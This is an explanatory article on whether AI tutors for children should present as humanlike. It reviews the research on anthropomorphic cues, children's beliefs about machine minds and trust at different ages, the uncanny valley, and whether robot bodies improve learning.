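# Should AI Systems That Teach Children Present as Humanlike?

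## What "humanlike" means in an AI tutor, and the choices it involves

AI tutors are computer systems that help children learn, including chatbots, voice assistants, toys and robots. Designers can present them to a child as something like a person, with a face, a name and talk of feelings, or plainly as machines. Psychologists call giving human characteristics to nonhuman things anthropomorphism, and children do it readily, whether or not a designer encourages them. Researchers disagree about how far a tutor should encourage it, and official rules differ between countries.

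Suppose a nine-year-old adds 1/2 and 1/4 and gets 2/6 because she added the top numbers together and the bottom numbers together. Two AI tutors could correct her using the same mathematics.

In the first, an animated otter called Ollie waves from the screen. A bright, childlike voice greets the girl by name, adds "I missed you!" and asks about the spelling test that worried her on Tuesday. When she enters 2/6, the voice says "I used to mix these up too" and points out that 2/6 is less than the half she started with. It suggests cutting the half into quarters and adds, "Trust me, it works every time." When she gets to 3/4, Ollie jumps in the air and says, "I'm so proud of you."

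The second product is a text box headed "Fractions practice", and its first line reads "This is a computer program. It can make mistakes, so check with your teacher if something looks wrong." It carries nothing over from Tuesday. After the answer 2/6, it shows the same comparison with a half, then the same suggestion about quarters. After the answer 3/4, it shows "Correct. You changed 1/2 into 2/4 before adding."

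| Choice | Ollie | "Fractions practice" |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Animated otter with eyes and gestures | Text box |
| Voice | Bright, childlike speech | None |
| Name | A personal name | The name of the task |
| Self-description | "I", with a past of its own | "A computer program" |
| Emotional language | "I missed you", "so proud of you" | Comments on the work only |
| Confidence | "Trust me, it works every time" | A warning about mistakes |
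| Memory | Brings up Tuesday's worry | Starts afresh each session |

A designer can make the choice in each row of the table independently. For example, a designer could keep the otter and have it explain that it is a program without feelings, or remove the otter and keep "I missed you" in the bare text box. Even with only two options per row, seven rows would give 2⁷ = 128 different tutors, and the two above are the extremes. A humanlike cue is any single feature that invites people to treat a machine as a person. Mechanical presentation is a design that shows and describes the system as a machine, with few or no such cues.

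### Cues that are easy to miss

Researchers who list humanlike cues find many more than seven. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of humanlike wording in 395 samples of machine-written text from 50 sources. Most of the text came from large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. Somebody had already called each sample humanlike or harmful, so the list shows which types can occur but not how often they do. One sample from Replika, a companion app, reads "You can't ignore me forever!" Another, from Meta AI, begins "Haha, I'm just an AI", which combines a humanlike laugh with an honest self-description, so the same short phrase is humanlike on one row of the table and not on another.

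Some humanlike cues hardly look like design decisions. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) reproduces an inventory by Feine and colleagues that lists response time and the animation that imitates typing alongside facial features, voice and praise. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats "I" and "me" as cues because they imply an inner life, and job titles as cues because people hold jobs. "Tutor" is one of its examples, so by that account calling a product an "AI tutor" is already a humanlike cue. The checklist for auditing chatbot replies in *Not What, But How* (2026) also counts validation and empathy, which would include a sentence as ordinary as "it makes sense that this felt hard".

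Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of under-18s who used chatbots built on large language models. They found four features that drove children to see the chatbots as humanlike: a humanlike persona, supportive companionship, adaptive scaffolding (help that adjusts to what the child has just done), and a non-human body, such as a fantasy character. So making Ollie an otter does not make him less humanlike in this sense. The findings are also awkward for anyone who wants a purely mechanical tutor, because even the plain text box gives a humanlike cue when it responds to the girl's particular mistake.

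Jayathilake and Ma explain the pattern with a theory from Epley and colleagues. People understand themselves better than they understand an unfamiliar machine, so they use themselves as a model for it. They do this more when they want to predict what the machine will do next, and also when they want company. Help that adjusts to the child strengthens the child's wish to predict, whatever the tutor looks like. A designer can make a tutor seem much less humanlike but probably cannot remove the impression entirely.

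Because the cues are separable, an experiment that changes several at once cannot show which of them mattered. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a well-known example, a 2018 experiment by Araujo on a company's chatbot. One version had the name Jamie and an informal style, while the other had a machine-style name and formal language. People saw the first version as more humanlike and felt more as though someone was present, but because the name and style changed together, the effect could have come from either or both. The participants were also not children.

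### Mind attribution, trust and liking

Humanlike cues matter because they may affect a child's beliefs and behavior, and here too one term covers several different effects.

Mind attribution is the belief that something can think, feel or sense. People separately attribute capacities for thinking (such as remembering and working things out), feeling (such as love and pride) and bodily sensation (such as hunger and pain). A girl can be sure that Ollie remembers her spelling test, unsure whether he is proud of her, and certain that he never gets hungry. Asking whether she thinks he is alive would not separate these beliefs, and her answer would change with her age.

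Trust also needs to be divided into epistemic trust, which is willingness to accept what an informant says as true, and social trust, which is willingness to confide in someone, rely on them or befriend them. Either can exist without the other. Most people accept a calculator's answer without question but would never tell it a secret, while many children would tell a best friend a secret but not copy that friend's sums. Liking is separate from both, since a child may enjoy the otter's jokes without believing him or confiding in him.

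Published studies do not always separate these concepts in the same way. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019) reviews 86 studies of children with robots and treats closeness, a feeling of connection that might grow into friendship, separately from trust. But its definition of trust covers both the expectation that someone will keep promises and reliance on that person's knowledge. A finding that a friendly robot "increased trust" could therefore mean that children believed the facts it gave them or that they expected it to keep its word, so a buyer of tutoring software should ask which was measured.

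More epistemic trust is good only up to a point. Over-trust means accepting a system's statements or advice more than its accuracy warrants. If a tutor gets 80 answers in 100 right and a child accepts all 100, she has accepted 20 wrong answers. If she accepts only 50, and all 50 are right, she has rejected 30 correct ones. To detect over-trust, a researcher has to know how accurate the tutor was and how often the child accepted its answers, and a questionnaire about trust measures neither.

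### How researchers measure these things

The simplest instrument is a rating scale. A researcher asks "Can Ollie feel sad?" or "How much do you like Ollie?" and the child picks a number or points to one of a row of faces. Ratings are easy to collect, and for private beliefs they may be as good a starting point as any. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) reports on children who made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. Afterwards the children credited the chatbot with humanlike abilities to perceive, feel, imagine and know, though they rated their parents higher overall. The parents' scores are useful as a comparison for the chatbot's.

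A selective trust task measures epistemic trust by having a child choose between two informants. The child first watches them name familiar things, which one does correctly while the other makes mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. Each informant then gives a different made-up name to an object the child has never seen, and the researcher asks the child what it is called. Over many trials, a child who ignores the informants' records will choose each one's answer about half the time, so clearly favouring the accurate informant shows that the child kept track. Researchers can also make the cues conflict, by making the machine accurate and the person wrong, or by giving the less accurate informant the friendlier face.

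Researchers can also measure other behaviour, such as whether a child changes a correct answer after the tutor contradicts it, how long she keeps talking, what she discloses, and whether she asks an adult to check. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary*, an essay by Ying Xu of Harvard University, reports that children in Xu's studies were quite talkative with AI agents but more talkative with people. With people, they were also more likely to steer the conversation and ask a series of follow-up questions. Asking the children to rate their enjoyment of the chat could easily have missed these differences.

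For most decisions about tutors, children's behaviour is stronger evidence than their ratings. A child gives up nothing by rating a tutor, but she does when she abandons her own answer. Children often say what they think the adult wants to hear, and young ones tend to pick the happiest face on the row, which hides any difference between two designs. The question can also plant the idea, so a child who had never wondered whether the otter gets sad may say yes when asked, perhaps as part of the game. And the same rating may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup's researchers gave this warning about a survey in which young people rated their AI companions, because respondents may expect different things of an AI companion and of a friend.

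Behaviour also needs interpreting, since a child may repeat the robot's answer out of politeness or because the experimenter is standing there. Half of the 86 robot studies that van Straten and colleagues reviewed had no more than 27 participants, and many used a "Wizard of Oz" arrangement, in which a hidden person operates the robot. The studies date from 2004 to 2017, so they describe how children deal with scripted or remote-controlled robots, not with a chatbot that can talk about anything for an hour.

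### The case for each kind of design

One argument for humanlike design is that it engages children. They already know how to deal with people, so a tutor that behaves like a person needs less explaining, and a child who enjoys the otter may practise fractions for longer. A stronger argument is that humanlike design may help children learn. Young children learn a great deal through conversation, where someone asks, waits, listens and responds, and a tutor that gives those social cues may have some of the same benefit. Xu has tested this with a smart speaker that reads a story aloud, pauses to ask what a character feels or what might happen next, and gives hints if the child is stuck. Children who had this dialogue understood the story better and picked up more vocabulary than children who only listened. In some contexts the gains were comparable to those from the same kind of dialogue with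 a person.

That evidence supports a tutor that converses, but it is much weaker support for one that says it is proud, because the comparison was between dialogue and no dialogue. The plain text box can also provide questions and hints. Engagement is also a somewhat suspect goal, since DeVrio and colleagues note that companies may add human traits to make a sale or to win trust that keeps people using the product.

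The argument for mechanical design is that a child should have accurate beliefs about what she is talking to, and that false beliefs can be harmful. DeVrio and colleagues list concerns from earlier work that users overestimate what the system can do, disclose sensitive information, or come to depend on it emotionally. Emotional dependence here means relying on a system for comfort or company so much that it is hard to stop, or that the system displaces people. Xu, who builds AI reading companions and thinks well of them, also wants adults to tell children openly that they are talking to a program. A published set of chatbot rules by Glaese and colleagues goes further and forbids the system to claim to be human or to have a body, relationships, opinions or emotions.

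The cases for and against humanlike tutors conflict less than their supporters sometimes suppose. The evidence on learning is mainly about tutors asking questions and responding to children, while the fears about dependence are mostly about tutors claiming to have feelings and promising company. Whether a designer can get the learning benefits without encouraging dependence is an empirical question that has to be tested separately for each humanlike cue.

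### How many children use such systems

In the United States, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or a companion (a system built or used for an ongoing personal relationship). *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports this figure from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17. According to the organisation's own summary, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), use rose from 36% at age 9 to 55% at 11 and 73% at 13. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. A quarter of the 9- to 12-year-olds used one every week, but only 15% of the users in that age group said they enjoyed AI "a lot".

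British figures are higher. On 24 November, the communications regulator Ofcom reported in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that eight in 10 children use them, compared with two thirds of adults. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, and 81% of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* instead gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17. Of the children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

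Gault reported on a Gallup study of an older group, an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show which came first.

The companionship figures differ widely, at 9% in one survey and 33% in another. Age accounts for some of the gap and wording probably for much of the rest. Chatterjee also described a survey of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, in which nearly two thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also turned to them for companionship or in moments of stress, worry or loneliness. A boy who anxiously asks ChatGPT whether he will pass chemistry would count towards that two thirds, though he might well tell Ofcom that he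 has never used a chatbot for company. Still, the JED figure shows that homework help and comfort often come from the same product, so a designer who intends a system purely as a tutor cannot assume that children will use it only for tutoring.

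## Finding out what children of different ages think the machine is

A child who turns to a homework program for comfort may believe that it cares about her, or she may know that it doesn't and like talking to it anyway. Her age gives some clue, because younger children generally think machines have more of a mind than older children do. But even four-year-olds deny that machines have certain capacities, and many fifteen-year-olds still believe they have some. Most of the evidence comes from studies of robots and voice assistants, which children saw in pictures or short videos or met in scripted sessions.

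### From three to five

*Behaving as or behaving as if?* (Severson and Carlson, 2010) reviewed research showing that three-year-olds expect animals, but not objects, to grow, breathe and have feelings. By the age of four, children rarely call a robot alive or say it has biological properties such as growth, yet they accept that it can think and have emotions.

Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, found that three-year-olds attributed more psychological properties to humanoid robots than four- and five-year-olds did, while the two older groups did not differ. Slightly older children may also pay more attention to evidence, such as whether a robot responds to them. *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with robot animals, some of which reacted to the child while others moved and made sounds regardless of what the child did.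 Older preschoolers attributed fewer biological properties to the unresponsive robots, but three-year-olds did not distinguish between the two kinds. However, interviews suit the youngest children poorly, and some of their answers may show only that they had trouble with the question.

The fullest account of five-year-olds comes from van den Berghe, de Haas and colleagues (2021), in *A toy or a friend?*, who questioned 104 Dutch children before and after a course of seven English lessons. In each lesson the child spent about 17 minutes with a tablet and a NAO, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall. The robot went by the name of Robin and followed a script in which it played a slightly more knowledgeable classmate. The interviewers asked twelve yes-or-no questions about Robin and followed each with "why?" These are the shares of children who said yes to six of them:

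| Can Robin... | Before the lessons | After the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| be happy? | 94% | 87% |
| think? | 78% | 65% |
| be sad? | 66% | 41% |
| recognise you? | 49% | 89% |
| feel pain? | 46% | 29% |
| grow? | 15% | 12% |

Children said yes to an average of 60% of the twelve questions before the lessons and 57% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But belief in Robin's sadness fell by 25 percentage points, and belief that Robin could recognise the child rose by 40.

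Robin's behaviour during the lessons may explain the change. The robot greeted children by name, mentioned earlier sessions and changed its eye colour to show happiness, but never showed sadness. Before the course, one child reasoned that Robin could not remember much because it had small ears. Afterwards, children pointed out that Robin said their names every time they played. Every child received the same greetings, so the study cannot prove that they caused the change. Still, the children seem to have drawn conclusions from what this particular robot did, so a tutor's cues can probably change quite specific beliefs within weeks.

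Van den Berghe and colleagues also looked for a link with vocabulary and found a weak and confusing one. Children who started with more humanlike beliefs about Robin did slightly worse on a test given a day or two after the last lesson (r = −0.21). Children whose beliefs became more humanlike during the course did slightly better on a test two to four weeks later (r = 0.21). The paper's abstract reports the first correlation as positive, but its results section reports it as negative. Each correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores, and the other four they calculated were not significant, so either finding could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that high expectations led to disappointment. It is also possible that children who were learning well warmed to the robot. These results are not a good reason to make a tutor more humanlike in the hope of teaching more words.

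### From five to eleven

During the primary school years, children attribute fewer mental abilities to machines overall and distinguish more sharply between different machines. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 144 Italian children aged five, seven and nine. Each child saw a picture of a person and a picture of one robot, either NAO or the more mechanical-looking Robovie, which has wheels instead of legs. The researchers asked 25 yes-or-no questions in five areas: perceiving, feeling, wanting and intending, imagining, and knowing. Out of five points in each area, the person averaged 4.6 and the robots 2.7.

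Five-year-olds rated the robots about half a point higher than older children did. They rated NAO above Robovie only for perceiving and knowing, while seven- and nine-year-olds rated NAO higher in every area except imagining. But five-year-olds were less willing than older children to say NAO could feel anger, sadness or fear, and they seem to have seen it as a cheerful playmate.

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, compared NAO with two devices that many children have at home, the Alexa voice assistant and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. They showed 127 American children aged four to eleven a video of about 20 seconds of each device, then asked whether it could think, feel scared, get hungry and so on. Children who said yes then chose "a little bit", "a medium amount" or "a lot", so each answer was scored from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot". For thinking, making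 choices and knowing good from bad, the averages were 1.19 for NAO and 1.06 for Alexa, both close to "a little bit", and 0.66 for Roomba.

Children who said that Alexa could think also tended to say that it had feelings and could get upset, but those answers were only weakly related to whether they thought it could feel hunger or pain. They appear to have pictured something that thinks and feels without a body. A text or voice tutor also has no body, so children may well think of it in much the same way. The children in the storytelling experiment also credited their chatbot with some ability to feel.

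Scores for thinking fell by about 0.16 points with each year of age. But when Flanagan and colleagues asked whether each device was more like a person or a computer, age made no reliable difference, and children of all ages put Alexa firmly towards the computer end. A five-year-old and an eleven-year-old may therefore agree that Alexa is like a computer but disagree about whether it can think. A parent who asks only whether a child knows Alexa is a computer won't learn whether the child believes it can think.

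When told that a device had hurt someone's toe or made someone cry, most children called it an accident. But until about the age of ten, most also thought the device could have chosen not to do it.

Some of the decline with age may come from the questions because, as Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge, young children tend to answer yes to an adult's yes-or-no questions. The Italian results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. A habit of saying yes should have raised the person's scores as well as the robots', but five-year-olds gave the person scores about half a point lower than older children did.

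### From nine to fifteen

The best-known study of older children put them in an uncomfortable situation. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, introduced Robovie to 90 American children, 30 each aged nine, twelve and fifteen. For 15 minutes Robovie shook hands, talked about coral, played "I Spy" and asked for a hug. An experimenter then interrupted the game and ordered it into a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair, that it had hurt feelings and that it was "scared of being in the closet", and the experimenter put it in anyway. A 50-minute interview followed, in which these shares of children said yes:

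| Question | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Robovie intelligent? | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| Can Robovie be sad? | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| Does Robovie have feelings? | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Can Robovie be your friend? | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| Could you trust Robovie with a secret? | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The nine- and twelve-year-olds hardly differed on most questions, and the decline came after age twelve. Overall, 54% of the children said that it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. Yet only 11% objected to selling Robovie, so even children who sympathised with it did not treat it as a person in every respect.

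These figures are surprisingly high compared with those from the video study, where scores for NAO's bodily and emotional experiences averaged 0.83 at a mean age of seven and a half and fell by about 0.25 a year. If that decline is linear, an eleven-year-old would score close to zero, yet 73% of twelve-year-olds thought Robovie could be sad. The two studies asked different questions about different robots, but the gap is most likely because the children in the video study watched a short clip, while the others spent a quarter of an hour with a robot that hugged them and said it was frightened.

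A hidden person was also controlling Robovie, though 81% of the children rejected that suggestion. They were responding to a person's social skill, which they took to be the robot's. Current chatbots can manage much of that conversation without an operator, so the Robovie figures, though older, may be a better guide than the lower ones from the Alexa video to how children would see a talkative tutor that claims to have feelings.

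### Belief, pretence or a new category

A child who says "yes, it is sad" may mean it as she would about a friend or a dog, or she may be pretending, as she does with a teddy bear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that she may instead be placing the machine in a new category between living and non-living things. When they asked children whether Robovie was alive, 14% said yes and 48% said no. The remaining 38% would not choose, like the child who called Robovie "half living, half not".

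The new-category reading also assumes that the child is sincere. It differs from ordinary belief in what she thinks the machine is, while pretence differs from both in how seriously she means her answer. The readings predict different things:

| Evidence | Ordinary belief | Pretence | New category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you have to pretend that it is sad?" | No | Yes | No |
| Who decides how it feels | The machine | The child | The machine |
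| Other capacities | Those of a living thing, including hunger and pain | Whatever the game needs | A stable mixture, such as feelings without hunger |
| Change with age | Fades as the child learns more | Fades along with pretend play | Becomes more refined but persists |

Severson and Carlson give a reason to doubt that children are mostly pretending. In pretend play, the child is in charge and can decide that a teddy has cheered up. A robot comes with a personality that someone else designed, so the child has little to invent. They add that a child who builds or controls a robot might well pretend with it.

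Severson also tested directly for pretence, in a dissertation that Kahn and colleagues describe. When seven- and ten-year-olds said that a robot dinosaur called Pleo could feel their touch, she asked whether they had to pretend that it could. She asked the same kind of question about other things, including a stuffed dog. The children said they were pretending about the stuffed dog but not about the dinosaur. Older children's answers about another robot, Robovie, also suggest that they weren't pretending. Severson and Carlson cite a finding that only 9% of twelve-year-olds report an imaginary companion, and far more twelve-year-olds than that said Robovie had feelings.

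Pretence can also be more subtle. People can become absorbed in a play without thinking that the actor is really King Lear, and a child might respond to a robot in the same half-committed way for an hour without considering what she believes. Her behaviour would not show what she thinks the robot is. Adults, for example, are polite to computers while insisting that computers do not deserve it.

The case that children place the machine in a new category is weaker than the case that they are not pretending. "Half living, half not" may describe a settled view, or it may be a child's way of saying that she is unsure. Asking the same child again months later would help to tell which, because a settled view should produce the same mixture of answers each time. Severson and Carlson also require that the attributions do not simply disappear as children grow up. The evidence on this is mixed, and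 fewer than half of the fifteen-year-olds attributed feelings to Robovie. They would also want to know whether children who grow up with more capable machines hold different views from earlier generations, which would take years of follow-up. For now, it is reasonable to assume that a school-age child who says a machine is sad probably means it, at least in part, and to ask her before assuming anything more. Whether pretence would excuse a humanlike design is a separate, ethical question.

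### How to ask a child

A parent, teacher or product tester can borrow methods from these studies for a conversation of about ten minutes. It will not be a validated test, but it should reveal more than asking whether the child knows that the tutor is a computer. With Ollie the otter, it might go like this:

1. Wait until the lesson is over and put the screen away, so that the child is not being polite to Ollie. Robovie once complimented children on their orange shoes when the shoes were not orange. More than half did not correct it, and many of those said that they had wanted to be polite or had felt awkward. Say "Ollie", because "he" and "it" both suggest an answer.
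2. Begin with an open question: "How would you explain Ollie to a friend who hasn't got one?" Note whether the child brings up feelings before you do.
3. Ask about thinking, feeling and the body separately, in mixed order: "Can Ollie remember last week, or not?" "Can Ollie feel sad, or not?" "Does Ollie get hungry, or not?" Accept "in between" and "I don't know". Then ask the same questions about a friend, a stuffed toy and a table.
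4. Ask "How do you know?" after every answer, whether it was yes or no. Flanagan and colleagues heard two ten-year-olds say that yelling at a device was not okay. One was worried about damaging its microphone and the other about making it sad.
5. After each yes about feelings, ask "Do you have to pretend that Ollie is sad, or not?" Ask the same about the stuffed toy. Then ask whether the child could decide that Ollie is happy instead.
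6. Repeat the questions after a few weeks of use, since beliefs about particular capacities can change quickly.

Above all, adults should avoid questions that assume an answer. "How does Ollie feel when you log off?" implies that Ollie feels something, and "Ollie can't really be sad, can he?" reveals what the adult wants to hear. Adults should also wait until the end to give their own explanation of what Ollie is.

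The answers are most useful in combination. Suppose a seven-year-old says that both Ollie and her teddy get sad when she leaves, but that she is pretending only about the teddy. When asked how she knows Ollie gets sad, she replies, "Ollie said he missed me." She has shown that she can tell pretence from belief and has identified the line in the script that persuaded her.

The question about the table helps when testing a whole group. Suppose 60% of four-year-olds say that Ollie can be sad and 20% say that a table can. If that 20% say yes to everything, their answers about Ollie don't show what they believe. Half of the other 80% said yes about Ollie, so 50% is a better estimate than 60% of how many four-year-olds believe Ollie can be sad.

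For children too young to explain themselves, Severson and Carlson suggest a task of sorting robots, people and dolls into groups for "real", "pretend" or both. Other researchers have children choose what they think is inside a robot.

### Where age averages mislead

An age group's average score may describe very few of the children in it. The fifteen-year-olds who met Robovie averaged about 2 out of 4 for belief in its mind. When Kahn and colleagues grouped children with similar answers, 12 of the 30 fifteen-year-olds fell into groups that averaged 3.4 or more, and 14 fell into a group that averaged about 1. A designer who planned for a mildly sceptical teenager would therefore misjudge most of them. Among the five-year-olds who had lessons with Robin, the average stayed stable, but 35 children came to see Robin as less humanlike and 24 as more so. Boys' scores fell during the course, but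 girls' did not.

Autistic children may also see a machine as more humanlike than averages from typically developing children suggest. *Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy (RAAT)* (Szymona, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 20 autistic and 20 typically developing Chinese children had to learn to distrust a NAO robot and to deceive it. The autistic children more often thought that the robot could grow up or feel pain, and those who saw it as more humanlike were slower to learn to distrust it (r = −0.46). Among the typically developing children, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.31). With so few children, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the link is specific to autism. It does give a reason to ask an autistic child what she thinks the machine is before relying on an average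 for her age.

Researchers know much less about lonely children. In the Robovie study, 84% of children said they might like to spend time with the robot if they were lonely, but the question was hypothetical and nobody had measured how lonely they were. Epley and colleagues theorize that people see things as more humanlike when they want company. If that is right, a lonely twelve-year-old will credit a friendly tutor with more feeling than her classmates do, and tests on a typical class will underestimate how humanlike the tutor seems to the children most likely to seek its company.

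## Choosing the body, face and voice

Suppose the company behind Ollie is deciding whether to keep the otter. Children may like him and will probably think he has more of a mind than a text box does, but whether he helps them learn depends partly on their age. Three-year-olds may find it easier to learn from a machine that seems to think for itself. By five, children care more about whether the machine is right, and from about nine, a very realistic face starts to put them off. In the largest experiment to test a physical body, children learned no more from a robot than from a tablet. Nearly all of this evidence comes from scripted or remote-controlled robots, which children often saw only on video.

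### At three, a machine may need to seem to have a mind

Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, reported that three-year-olds trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, especially if they believed that the robots could think. Young (2020), in *What makes a good robot teacher?*, describes the published version of the work, which used the selective trust task. In the first experiment, 60 three-year-olds watched videos of two NAO robots answering a woman's questions. Children who believed more strongly that the robots could think and make decisions were more likely to favour the accurate one.

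In the second experiment, 47 other three-year-olds saw a pair of faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins. These had the same robotic voice as the robots but spoke only after a hand pulled a string. The children could tell which machine had been right, yet they did not consistently accept its names for the new objects. Brink and Wellman concluded that a child this age needs both accuracy and some sign that the machine can think for itself.

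That may be true, but besides having no face, the sea urchins didn't interact with the woman and needed somebody to pull a string, and the researchers introduced them as "machines". Any of these differences could have put the children off. Children who credited the sea urchins with more thought were also no more likely to favour the accurate one. If, as the theory says, believing that an accurate machine has a mind makes a child trust it, that belief should have helped here too, unless hardly any of the children held it strongly enough. I therefore wouldn't conclude that a toy for three-year-olds needs a humanoid body.

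 A simpler machine that visibly responds to people might do just as well.

### By five, accuracy matters more than shape

In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Concordia University in Montreal tested whether children would rather learn from an accurate robot, NAO, or an inaccurate person. Three-year-olds accepted the robot's and the person's names for new objects about equally often. Five-year-olds learned significantly more from the robot, even though they knew it had mechanical parts inside. The researchers repeated the experiment with new groups of children and Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot, and got the same results at both ages. A humanoid shape therefore made no visible difference, although Cozmo does have a face, with animated eyes on a screen.

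In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) tested robots that showed minimal signs of agency and gave information without speech. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to follow an accurate robot over an inaccurate person, while five-year-olds followed the accurate robot. This is a conference poster whose summary gives no sample sizes or scores, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its strength.

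| Accurate informant | Inaccurate informant | Three-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAO | NAO | Favoured the accurate one | Not tested |
| Faceless machine | Faceless machine | No consistent preference | Not tested |
| NAO | Person | No preference | Favoured NAO |
| Cozmo | Person | No preference | Favoured Cozmo |
| Robot with minimal agency | Person | Hesitated to follow the robot | Followed the robot |

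Age and method each explain part of this pattern. Three-year-olds followed the accurate NAO when the alternative was another NAO, but not when it was a person. The children were the same age in both cases, so the difference probably comes from the method. Young children seem to trust a person even after that person makes mistakes. Between ages three and five, the Concordia method stayed the same but the children's choices changed, which points to age.

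An earlier Concordia experiment suggests that the three-year-olds were not guessing when they split evenly between robot and person. In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2023), a robot pointed at a toy in a transparent box while a person pointed at an empty one. Both then pointed at boxes that the child could not see into. Three-year-olds asked the robot for help more often and correctly said that it had been the accurate one, so they knew which informant was better. Yet when they had to say where the toy was, they followed the person as often as the robot.

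No five-year-olds in these experiments had to choose between two faceless machines, so the results can't be compared directly with Brink and Wellman's. The pattern at five also comes from a single research group. According to Technology Decisions' *Competent robots preferred to incompetent human teachers*, the group described its 2023 study as the first to set a robot against a person in this way. A child at home usually has one tutor rather than two to choose between, so these tasks provide little evidence about what happens when that tutor starts making mistakes.

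### When a face becomes too realistic

Adults tend to like robots that look somewhat human but feel uneasy about robots that look almost human. Researchers call this drop in liking the uncanny valley. To find out at what age it begins, Brink, Gray and Wellman (2019), in *Creepiness Creeps In*, tested 240 children aged 3 to 18, most of them recruited at a natural history museum. Each child watched a 16-second video of a robot called Kaspar moving its head. Half saw its humanlike face, and the other half saw it from behind, where only wiring and electrical parts were visible. The children then said whether the robot was nice or creepy, and whether it made them feel happy or weird.

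Brink and colleagues estimated how much creepier children found the face than the wiring at different ages, with zero meaning no difference. The estimate was −0.08 at age four, 0.13 at eight, 0.18 at nine and 0.55 at sixteen. The results at four and eight could easily be due to chance, so the researchers concluded that the uncanny valley appears at about nine.

The gap may not appear suddenly at nine, however. The estimates come from a model in which the gap changes steadily with age, and they rise by about 0.05 a year. Nine is the age at which the gap became large enough to detect with this number of children, and a larger study might have detected it at seven or eight. Designers can expect unease to grow gradually through the primary school years.

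The youngest children showed nearly the opposite of an uncanny valley. Four-year-olds who thought the robot had more of a mind found it less creepy, but this link had faded by about age ten. Brink and colleagues suggest that older children have learned not to expect a mind in a machine, so a machine that seems to have one disturbs them, but their evidence is only a correlation. They also think the unease may disappear among children who grow up with humanlike robots, and their data date from 2015 and 2016.

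Children of all ages found NAO, which looks like a friendly film robot, less creepy than either view of Kaspar. Older children therefore seem to object to near-human realism, not to humanlike design in general. A cartoon otter is unlikely to bother them, though large eyes might. *The uncanny valley effect in typically developing children* found that children's liking for pictures of faces fell as the faces became more realistic and then rose again, and that children liked the faces less when the eyes were enlarged. Autistic children showed neither effect, so each group's reactions may be a poor guide to the other's.

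Giving a tutor eyes does not guarantee that a child will read its gaze as she would a teacher's. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, Manzi (2026) reports that young children worked out what a person liked from where the person looked, but did not do the same with a robot.

In an essay for the general public, Brink and Wellman (2017) suggested that robots for young children should look more human or seem to have minds of their own, and that robots for older children should not look humanlike. Later evidence supports this only in part. Whether a robot seems to have a mind may matter to three-year-olds, but the Concordia five-year-olds did well without a humanoid robot. The case against humanlike looks for older children applies mainly to very realistic faces.

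### Whether a body helps children learn

The English lessons that changed what Dutch five-year-olds believed about the robot Robin were part of a larger experiment, which tested whether the robot added anything to the lessons. Vogt and colleagues (2019), in *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*, had a final sample of 194 children. A draft of the paper gives detailed scores for 192 of them, aged five and six, in four groups. The first group learned 34 English words from a robot that acted out each word, for instance by holding up fingers for a number. The second group's robot sometimes pointed but did not act out words. Both groups played the lesson's games on a tablet while the robot talked. The third group had only the tablet, which played the same lesson in the robot's voice. The fourth group danced with the robot and had no lessons.

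| Group | Words translated into Dutch before the lessons (of 34) | Words translated two to five weeks after (of 34) | Picture test just after (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that acted out words | 3.4 | 8.2 | 29.3 |
| Robot that did not | 3.6 | 8.0 | 29.5 |
| Tablet with the robot's voice | 3.9 | 8.4 | 29.4 |
| Dancing only | 2.8 | 4.3 | 25.0 |

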